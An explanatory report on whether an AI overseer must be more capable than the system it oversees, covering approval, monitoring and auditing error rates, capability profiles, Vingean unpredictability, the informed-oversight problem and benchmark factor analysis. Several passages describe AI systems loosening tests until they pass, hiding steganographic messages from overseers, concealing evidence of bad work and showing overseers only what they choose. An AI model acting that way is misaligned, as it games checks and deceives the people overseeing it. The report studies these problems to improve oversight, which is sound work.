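# Must an overseer outmatch the system it oversees on every capability?

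## What an overseer does and what outmatching would mean

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, consisting of monitoring and intervening, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. In this report, an *overseer* is a person, a group or another AI model that evaluates, approves, monitors or audits the outputs or actions of an AI system, which we call the *overseen system*. The overseer is often the weaker of the two. A company may have a small, cheap model watch a large one, and people now approve work that they could not have produced themselves. Whether an overseer must be more capable than the system it oversees depends on what "more capable" means and on which part of the overseer's work is being considered.

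Suppose an engineer has an hour to review a two-thousand-line change to her company's software, written by a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands over many steps. This situation is ordinary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The agent made the change in twenty minutes. The engineer would have needed two weeks, and one part relies on an algorithm she could not have devised. She runs the tests, closely reads the lines that touch passwords and payments, and asks why a file unrelated to the task has changed.

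She can do all this without being able to write the code, but she must know what the software is for, notice if the agent loosened a test until it passed, and keep her doubts when the agent's summary is fluent and confident. Reviewers often fall short of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

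### Four jobs under one name

The engineer's job is approval, which means she can refuse a single finished piece of work before anyone uses it. The word "oversight" also covers three other jobs. One is scoring outputs for training, where people or a grader model mark what the system produces, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Another is monitoring, where a person or model reads the system's actions or written reasoning and flags suspect cases, usually while the system is still at work. The third is auditing and investigation, which examine the system itself. An auditor looks for bad tendencies before release, and an investigator reconstructs what happened after an incident. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes oversight as monitoring, auditing and investigation,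 and doesn't include approval or scoring.

The jobs differ in how much time the overseer has and in the consequences of a mistake. An auditor may spend weeks on one model, while a monitor may have only seconds to respond. If a reviewer wrongly approves a change, one bad change goes into use, whereas a grader that wrongly rewards bad work teaches the system to repeat it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of overseer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which reports on an automatic code reviewer they built at OpenAI. Their training-time graders could be over-sensitive and could use extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. The reviewer they shipped had to read ambiguous code with incomplete specifications, and developers would ignore it if it raised too many false alarms. They concluded that a single checker for both purposes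 risks failing at both.

Jordan Taylor, first author of the AISI report behind that description, draws a related distinction between oversight and *scalable oversight*. Oversight in the report's sense is the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. This demands less than scalable oversight, the research programme on whether supervision can become robust enough to train superhuman systems. An argument that the overseer must be the stronger party may therefore apply to the grader but not to the investigator.

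One person seldom does all of this. For a hospital that uses AI to read scans, Gaube and colleagues propose that a radiologist correct individual reports, a system designer watch for declining accuracy across many cases, and a compliance officer have the power to order retraining. They add that to intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it.

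### Two ways for a check to fail

An overseer can make a mistake by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. When it refuses an item or warns about it, that flag is a *positive*. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad items the overseer flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good items it flags. The share of bad items that get through is one minus the true positive rate. Engineers also call the true positive rate *recall*, and they call the share of flags that are correct *precision*.

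*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both errors from a system in daily use. OpenAI's coding agent works inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. To act outside it, for example to reach the network, the agent needs approval from a second model. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second model, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route by itself after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

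To measure the true positive rate, Trębacz and colleagues constructed cases in which an agent oversteps by sending data where it should not go, weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of them, so it would have let about one in ten through. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, which puts the false positive rate near 0.9% if the users were right. Some users may have been wrong, since the researchers also observe that people approve commands without understanding them, out of fatigue or lack of expertise.

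Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand reviewed actions is harmful. Out of 100,000 reviewed actions, 100 are harmful, and the reviewer stops about 90 of them. It also refuses about 900 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About ten in eleven refusals are mistakes, and a person who has to investigate every refusal will soon stop looking carefully.

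The two rates also separate skill from strictness. An overseer that refuses everything has a true positive rate of 100% and no skill at all, so a catch rate means little until one knows the false alarms that came with it. The code-review team could move one and the same model along this trade-off by instruction, from "report only the most critical issues" to "share as many findings as possible". Greater ability had a different effect: when they let GPT-5 see the whole body of code and run it, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. To decide which comments were worth making, Trębacz and colleagues used this expression:

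P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P is a probability and C is a cost, so the expression weighs the harm a correct comment prevents against the time someone spends checking it and the damage a wrong one does. The result can be negative even for a correct comment, as in their example of a remark about a typo in somebody's private research notebook.

### Three claims about what the overseer needs

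Five skills matter for these jobs. *Verification* is deciding whether an answer or piece of work is correct. *Detection* is noticing that a system has done something it shouldn't, perhaps where nobody asked the overseer to look. *Domain knowledge* is knowing the subject of the work, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for taking over when automation fails. *Speed* matters because agents generate actions and text faster than people can meaningfully review them. *Resistance to manipulation* is judging the work rather than its presentation. Mitchell and colleagues report that some users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

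The overseer's *capability profile* is the list, or vector, of its scores on n skills, a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where higher scores are better. The overseen system's profile on the same skills is s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). "The overseer must outmatch the system" can mean at least three things.

The *dominance requirement* is that aᵢ ≥ sᵢ for every skill i. A single shortfall anywhere breaks it.

The *average requirement* is that the overseer has more general ability than the system: w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ > w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where each weight wᵢ is how much skill i counts and the weights add up to one. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

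The *threshold requirement* is that the overseer meets a minimum, aₖ ≥ tₖ, on each skill k in some short list, where each tₖ is fixed and does not depend on the system's profile s.

Here are invented scores out of 100 for the engineer and the coding agent, with the minimum score her job as approver might require in each skill.

| Skill | Engineer | Coding agent | Minimum for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
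| Verification | 70 | 85 | 60 |
| Detection | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| Domain knowledge | 55 | 90 | 40 |
| Speed | 10 | 95 | none |
| Resistance to manipulation | 75 | 50 | 70 |

She fails the dominance requirement on three of the five skills and, with equal weights, fails the average requirement by 55 to 76. Yet she meets every minimum. Speed has no minimum because she can hold the change back until she has finished reading. The minimums depend on the job as much as on the person. If her employer moved her to live monitoring, speed would need a minimum, perhaps 60, and she would no longer qualify, even though her abilities had not changed.

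Whether an overseer meets the average requirement depends heavily on the weights. If detection and resistance to manipulation each get half the weight, the engineer wins by 70 to 55. Anyone who holds that the overseer needs more general ability therefore has to say how much each skill counts, or show that the scores rise and fall together so closely that the weights hardly matter. A high average can also hide a fatal gap. An overseer with scores of 95, 90, 100, 90 and 30 beats the coding agent by 81 to 76 but still believes whatever the agent tells it.

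Dominance does not guarantee the minimums either. An overseer who scores 20 on everything dominates a system that scores 15 on everything, but neither can tell good code from bad. Comparing the two profiles skill by skill is also odd, because the engineer's review depends on how her resistance to manipulation compares with the agent's ability to persuade, and how her ability to spot problems compares with its ability to hide them. A longer list of skills would include persuasion and concealment, and the dominance requirement would have her match the agent on those too, although being better at deception would not obviously help her read code.

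If the resistance an overseer needs rises with every gain in the agent's persuasiveness, the threshold for that skill isn't fixed, and she has to keep improving as the agent does, even if a fixed level of domain knowledge is enough. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Maja Trębacz described a similar goal, in which people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Time also matters, since an overseer may meet a threshold with an hour per action but not with a minute. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that whoever oversees many actions has to set a budget for each, for instance in hours of human labour, and that this budget determines how subtle a problem the overseer can resolve.

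### Who holds which claim

Under the dominance requirement, an overseer must be better than the system it oversees at every skill. Stated this way, it looks like a position nobody would defend, and the standard definitions of scalable oversight seem to rule it out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research on techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

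But much of this research tries to restore the overseer's superiority. A person who is weaker than the system is supposed to become stronger than it with the help of AI assistants, more computing power and more time to think, and to stay stronger as the system improves. The most demanding version aims for dominance in knowledge, with an overseer that knows everything the system knows. The article *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on Arbital, a site largely about AI alignment, shows the reasoning for AI systems that choose whichever action their overseer would rate highest. It starts from the premise that such systems work best with a very smart overseer. To get one, it proposes giving a weak agent a long time to think, so that it can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which then oversees the next, and so on. At each step the overseer starts out slightly less smart than the agent it oversees,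 and extra thinking time has to make up the difference.

Like the average requirement, the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that one number can stand for a whole capability profile, though measurements of real models cast doubt on this. The paper models oversight as a game between two players of unequal capability, each with an Elo rating, as in chess, for skill at the game. The rating depends on the player's general intelligence. It is flat while the player is too weak to play at all, then rises linearly, and levels off once more intelligence no longer helps. The model gives a probability that oversight succeeds, so it does not strictly require the overseer to outmatch the system.

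Bodkin and colleagues make a concrete proposal for the threshold requirement. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, with no AI help in the room. The contributors must show deep understanding of the design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis. They need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general understands. If they fall short, development of that contribution stops until they have fixed the failure. The standard applies to the team jointly, so some responsible human must understand each key aspect, but no single person has to understand them all. The auditors never compare the humans with the model that wrote the code. The proposal builds on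 earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Whether engineers who pass such an examination also catch more bad code is a separate empirical question.

To test any of these claims, researchers need an overseer who is weaker than the system in some known respect, and a way to find out afterwards who was right. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who picks an answer. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge hears no opponent. *Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, places a model between two groups. Non-experts who know less than the model try to get reliable work out of it, and experts who know more take no part until they grade the result.

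## The argument from general intelligence, and why superiority is not sufficient

People who think an overseer has to be smarter than the system it oversees usually mean smarter in general. They think the advantage of intelligence carries over from one task to the next, so a more intelligent system will eventually do something its overseer can't follow. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, points to the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that people already control nation states, whose pooled skills and knowledge exceed any individual's. The comparison is limited because a state consists of people, who can leak its plans or refuse its orders. Examples like these don't settle much, and the better arguments try to explain why a weaker overseer would fail.

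### Predicting a stronger player

One of these arguments goes back to the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected it, replying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write down what a much cleverer character would think of, because thinking of it takes that cleverness.

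Chess gives a more exact version of the argument. Arbital's *Deep Blue* describes the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves, a limit called *Vingean unpredictability*.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

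The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's every move would be its equal only at chess, so the step from "same decisions" to "equally smart" holds only if the predictions cover every domain. A person with no talent for chess can also predict every move by running a copy of the program, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition "without machine aid". Overseers have machines, and they can often run a system in a test environment before they rely on it.

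A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict the result. Arbital describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the odds the spectator would give for Deep Blue's move in that position. The spectator's forecast for any single turn is therefore the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. If Deep Blue plays a move that the spectator thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

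This is of limited help to an overseer. The spectator can forecast the result because everyone knows that Deep Blue selects moves to win at chess, but an overseer often still has to find out whether an AI system is pursuing what its users want. If it isn't, a surprising action may mean that the system has found a better way to achieve a different goal.

The larger gap in the argument is that an overseer can judge an action she couldn't have predicted. The engineer reviewing the coding agent's change couldn't have devised its algorithm, and so couldn't have predicted it, but she can read and test it. A weak chess player who would never have found a checkmate can confirm, once it is on the board, that the king has no escape. Approval needs this kind of judgement. Prediction matters more to an auditor, who has to say before release how a system will behave in untested situations. Even the auditor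 needs to know the system's tendencies rather than its exact moves. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to think it would play to win, though they couldn't have said where it would move next.

### Plans that people would not recognise

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls a system cognitively uncontainable when people can't think of all the strategies it might use. Vingean unpredictability is one cause of this. Greater intelligence is the classic reason, but a program that is less competent than a human overall can also surprise people if it works in a rich domain and searches a part of it that people find hard to explore. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing surprising things are of this kind. So an overseer that was better than the system at everything would still meet actions it hadn't expected.

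In some domains, though, extra intelligence gives no advantage. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, because perfect play is within human reach. This holds only if the opponent can't act outside the game. In Arbital's example, the program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The abilities an overseer needs therefore depend on how many options the system really has, and even a computer playing a simple game may have many options outside it.

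The hardest case for a weaker overseer is *strong* cognitive uncontainability, in which the system uses facts the overseer doesn't know in strategies the overseer wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner, or even an exact blueprint, as a solution. *Strong uncontainability*, a longer treatment of the idea that sets the example in the tenth century, lists knowledge the person lacks, such as how pressure relates to temperature and that electricity can power a compressor motor. The weak chess player knows the rules of chess and lacks only the ability to calculate far enough ahead, whereas the householder doesn't know the rules by which the machine works.

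But Arbital specifies that the householder sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". An overseer can often ask for a trial or an explanation. In an afternoon's trial, the householder would feel the cold air without needing to know any physics. But a trial can't establish that the machine does nothing else. The refrigerants in many twentieth-century air conditioners damaged the ozone layer, and no test in a single house would have revealed it. An explanation could have revealed it, but only if it came from somebody who knew about the damage and was willing to mention it.

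Overseers should expect more such surprises in domains that people understand less well. *Strong uncontainability* contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemists know their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and newly found ways to exploit it have often astonished people, so more such discoveries are likely. This is a reason to worry particularly about whether the overseer can resist manipulation.

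The same article argues from history that the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, so there is little reason to think the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens, is weak evidence against this, because their absence would be even harder to explain if physics still held a surprise as large as faster-than-light travel. The historical argument also fits a different conclusion from the one its users want, because people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. The tenth-century householder lacked knowledge, which a patient teacher could have supplied. It is an open question whether an AI could always teach humans in this way, since there might be ideas that no one could explain to a human, just as no one could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

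### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies these ideas to the moment when people must approve an AI's most consequential plan. He thinks the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need to use it for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on, though he offers it as a measure of difficulty and doesn't recommend it.

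In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI is smarter than people in the domain where they use it, so they can't go through all the possibilities it examined. The consequences of its output also depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. If people couldn't have made the plan themselves, it must rest on at least one fact they didn't know, namely that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. Watching the AI's behavior doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that understands its situation can choose what to let people see, including signs of how capable it is. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check first and then safely use.

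Yudkowsky writes that an AI whose plans a person can fully understand beforehand must be much weaker than humans in that domain. He adds that nobody could be sure of understanding the plans of a hostile human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. If he is right, an overseer with a narrow lead is not much better off than one with no lead. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and believes that people with a century and unlimited retries could solve it. He is pessimistic because people have to succeed on the first try that matters.

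The argument's weakest step is inferring that people cannot check a plan because they did not already know a fact it relies on. A plan can come with a derivation, or with an experiment that anyone can repeat, and people can learn the fact by checking it. The argument is stronger for side effects, which are also the problem in the air conditioner example, because it is easier to confirm that a plan reaches its target than to confirm that it does nothing else. This may not matter much for a plan that people can try on a small scale and reverse, but a plan that releases self-replicating machines may not allow a small-scale trial.

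Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it fits badly with practical experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. How far this holds for AI is an empirical question. Christiano also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He argues that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by advancing alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly what an unaligned AI could do, and that no single contribution would have to save the world. The overseer would then check many smaller pieces of work instead of one irreversible plan, and a mistake in one piece need not be fatal.

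Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how strange an AI's knowledge will be. Yudkowsky expects AI to think in ways utterly alien to people. Christiano considers it quite possible that AI systems will know much the same things as humans, only slightly better, or that they will understand less but think faster. In either case, the overseer would encounter fewer designs it could not understand.

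Christiano is confident in checking, but that doesn't commit him to a fixed threshold. He expects AI systems to become "wildly superhuman", and doubts that people could build any reward function that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the system. So both men expect a grader that doesn't improve to fail at scoring outputs in training.

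### Mathematics before deception

One hopeful response to Yudkowsky is that there may be a stage at which an AI is clever enough to be useful but can't yet deceive the people who check its work. In an online discussion of his argument, one commenter imagined asking a language model for a textbook on AI alignment, as good as ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's ability might write in twenty years, and having today's experts check it. The commenter argued that humans evolved among other humans who lied to them but didn't evolve to do mathematics or physics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would pass people at mathematics long before it passed them at deception. The experts could also reset the model, ask for several textbooks and compare the proofs, so that a deceptive model would have to plant matching flaws without any memory of its other attempts.

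Others were sceptical. One pointed out that people fall for crude manipulation every day, which suggests that their natural defences are not strong. Another argued that a useful textbook would have to describe an AI that is secure against attack, and that a model able to reason about attacks at that level could probably also deceive its readers. A third observed that alignment mostly doesn't involve proving hard theorems, and that a model able to write the book would have to understand agents and deception because the subject is full of both. In reply to the security argument, the original commenter said that a talent for the mathematics of security doesn't bring the social knowledge needed to fool people, and that some human security researchers have the talent without the knowledge.

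Nobody in the exchange had measurements, and the argument depends heavily on what "evenly" means. Saying that a system improves evenly at mathematics and deception requires a common scale for the two, and the evolutionary argument provides only a guess about where humans stand on each. If real systems improve unevenly, finding the order in which they overtake people requires testing each skill separately. The hopeful proposal is close to a threshold requirement, because the experts would be far worse mathematicians than the model and would need only enough skill to follow its proofs and notice a trick.

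### When the smarter overseer fails

Christiano's *informed oversight problem* shows that an overseer much smarter than the system can still fail, although the arguments so far have treated that case as safe. In the example that first motivated the problem, a system that has to draw an original picture plagiarizes instead, copying an existing picture with a few changes. The system needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer, even if it is a far better artist and critic, would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it isn't a copy.

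jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, sets the problem out formally for a strong overseer and a weak system. The system produces an output y, and training pushes it towards outputs that the overseer scores highly. Call the overseer's score R(y) and the true value of the output U(y). The training works as intended if the score is an *efficient* estimate relative to the system, which means that the system can't tell in which direction the score is wrong. If K stands for everything the system knows, the condition is that for every output y it might produce,

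E[R(y) | K] = E[U(y) | K]

where E[… | K] is the expected value given that knowledge. When this holds, the system gets the best score by doing the best work. The difficulty is that K includes how the system arrived at y, and an overseer who sees only y doesn't know that, however smart it is.

Suppose a system draws pictures of cats. The overseer wants pictures without *steganography*, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking data, but can't tell which pictures contain a message. A clean picture is worth 1, a picture with a message is worth 0, and nine pictures in ten are clean, so the overseer gives every picture 0.9. Its scores are right on average. But the system can tell which pictures it has tampered with, so it can predict that the score is 0.1 too low for each clean picture and 0.9 too high for each of the others. The condition fails for every picture, and training does not discourage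 hidden messages.

jessicat also describes a partial Sudoku. The overseer wants some squares of a puzzle filled in so that they fit a complete solution. The system solves the whole puzzle and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of those the overseer finds don't match the squares it has received. Its own skill at Sudoku therefore doesn't tell it whether these particular squares can be completed.

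Two more examples use a *one-way function*, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. The output is quick to compute, but there is no known practical way to get from an output back to an input. In one example, the overseer wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some x, where O is the function and 111x is an input that begins with three ones. The system picks an x, puts 111 in front of it and computes y. The overseer can't tell whether the system did as it was asked, because y looks random.

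In the other version, the overseer wants a string that is *not* O(111x) for any short x. The intended method is to generate a string at random, which will almost certainly work. But a dishonest system can choose a short x, compute O(111x) and present the result as random, and the overseer won't be able to tell the difference.

In each case the overseer lacks a fact that the system has, such as the rest of the grid or the input x that produced the string. Greater intelligence would make up for this only if it let the overseer work out the fact from the output, which for SHA-256 would mean breaking the hash function. The overseer needs to know only what bears on whether this one output is good, not everything the system knows.

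### What the system can prove

A comment at the foot of Arbital's *Informed oversight* separates these examples by the evidence the system could offer. With the partial Sudoku, the system can show its full grid, and the overseer can check that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the grid agrees with the puzzle and the squares already handed over. With the string that should come from 111x, the system can reveal x, and the overseer can run the function once and compare the output with the string. It's easy to reward the system for providing this evidence. Superiority is not sufficient in these cases, because the smarter overseer fails without the evidence. Nor is it necessary, because a much weaker overseer succeeds with the evidence, and even a child could check the Sudoku grid.

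The hidden message and the supposedly random string are harder to check, because only bad work has a short proof, and the system that holds the proof would lose by showing it. For the string, that proof is the dishonest system's x. An honest system has no x to reveal, so the overseer would have to try every short x itself to clear the string. If "short" means up to 20 binary digits, that is about two million attempts, which a laptop can manage. If it means up to 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 80,000 years.

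For the random string, the overseer could insist that the system use a provably random procedure. jessicat doubts that this extends to problems much different from that one. A more general remedy is to let the overseer see the system's reasoning as well as its output, but the overseer then has to understand how the system thinks. The overseer could also reject any output without a proof of good work. That would block the hidden messages, but also every clean picture and every air conditioner whose workings the overseer couldn't follow.

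Real work seldom comes with conclusive proof for or against it. According to the comment on Arbital, there are likely to be many arguments on both sides, and the central problem is how to draw out the negative ones. Rewarding the system for useful information about its own output would teach it to produce work with a lot to reveal, because it also chooses the output.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes deterring concealment with large penalties, even when the overseer rarely detects it. If concealment gains the system g, and the overseer catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty L, then the system gains g − pL on average. This is negative when L is greater than g/p. With one chance in a thousand of detection, the penalty has to be more than a thousand times the gain.

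The proposal needs a set of possible hints that always includes at least one that can expose the concealment, so that the overseer has some chance of detecting it. Saunders acknowledges that the probability of detection is hard to estimate. For the string with an x of up to 100 digits, an overseer that tested one x at random would need a penalty about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times the gain. In practice, the system would never incur that penalty during training, so it would have to understand the rule without ever having been penalized.

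## How uneven AI capabilities are, and whether one number describes them

If intelligence is a single quantity, a model that is better than others at mathematics should usually be better at law and programming too. Psychologists have tested this idea on people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability, *g*, affected performance on all of them. Researchers now apply his methods to AI, with models in place of people and *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests.

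### How factor analysis works

Suppose a hundred models each take ten benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. The simplest version has only one:

score of model m on test i = μᵢ + λᵢ × g(m) + e

Here μᵢ is the average score of all the models on test i, and g(m) is the general ability of model m. The *loading* λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on that ability, and e is the part of model m's score on test i that the other terms don't explain. If e is usually small, we can predict all ten of a model's scores from g(m).

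Analysts summarise the result as a share of *variance*, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, called the first component. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.79 give about 81%, and twelve unrelated tests give 8%. Four unrelated tests give 25%, so the same share is weaker evidence of correlation when it comes from fewer tests.

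### One number per model

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%, so by this measure AI models look more one-dimensional than people.

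Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark one difficulty number, D, on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit higher, it scores 73% if α is 1 and 88% if α is 2. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

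For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also accounted for 85% of the variation in a measure outside the benchmarks, the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Game models of oversight that give each player one rating for general intelligence need a scale of this kind. But Ho and colleagues say it is "of course not the case" that one number captures a model's capabilities. They used one because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work.

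### What the common factor might be

A large common factor doesn't prove that one ability produces all the scores. As Krakauer points out, models are not a random sample of a population, because developers build each one to improve on the last. Later models tend to be better at everything, so the scores would correlate even if developers had to work on every skill separately.

Zhu tested this using release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample is small enough that the true drop could be zero. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor among openly available models seems to be a proxy for model size. Treating size separately from capability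 in a statistical model improved its predictions of scores on new benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all.

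The difference affects how realistic it is to hope that an AI could master mathematics before it could deceive its checkers. The two skills would be hard to separate in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer might build an AI that was excellent at mathematics and still bad at lying, provided that nothing in its training rewarded lying.

### What the single number leaves out

Among its more varied benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the first component explained only about half the variance. The second component was of borderline significance. Models that ranked high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and weak on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude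 models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Such patterns improve predictions only a little. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models. A structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with the smallest average error, by a narrow margin.

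The general factor may also explain less of the variation in scores than it once did. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variation peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. But the last period contains only four models. Three components can always account for four models completely, so the first component's share would have been at least a third whatever the scores were. The fall is therefore little more than a reason to repeat the analysis with more models.

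One number is a good start for choosing between two AI monitors, but an average can hide an important difference. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) describe two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An employer would be unwise to treat them as interchangeable, because a person can plan around failures on the hardest tasks but would hardly think to look for failures on trivial ones.

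### Models compared with people

All the analyses so far compare models with other models. A strong common factor means that models rank in much the same order on every test, but their strengths and weaknesses can still be very different from a person's, as the invented scores below (out of 100) illustrate.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50 | 70 | 90 | 35 |
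| Competition mathematics | 40 | 65 | 90 | 20 |
| Counting where lines cross | 10 | 20 | 30 | 98 |
| Tracking which boxes are empty | 15 | 30 | 45 | 95 |
| Average | 29 | 46 | 64 | 62 |

Model C beats B and B beats A on every test, by equal steps, so one factor explains 100% of the variance among the models. Yet all three models are far better at science than at counting crossings, while the person is far better at counting crossings than at science. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it subtracts the models' average score on each test (μᵢ in the formula), which is 70 for science and 20 for counting crossings.

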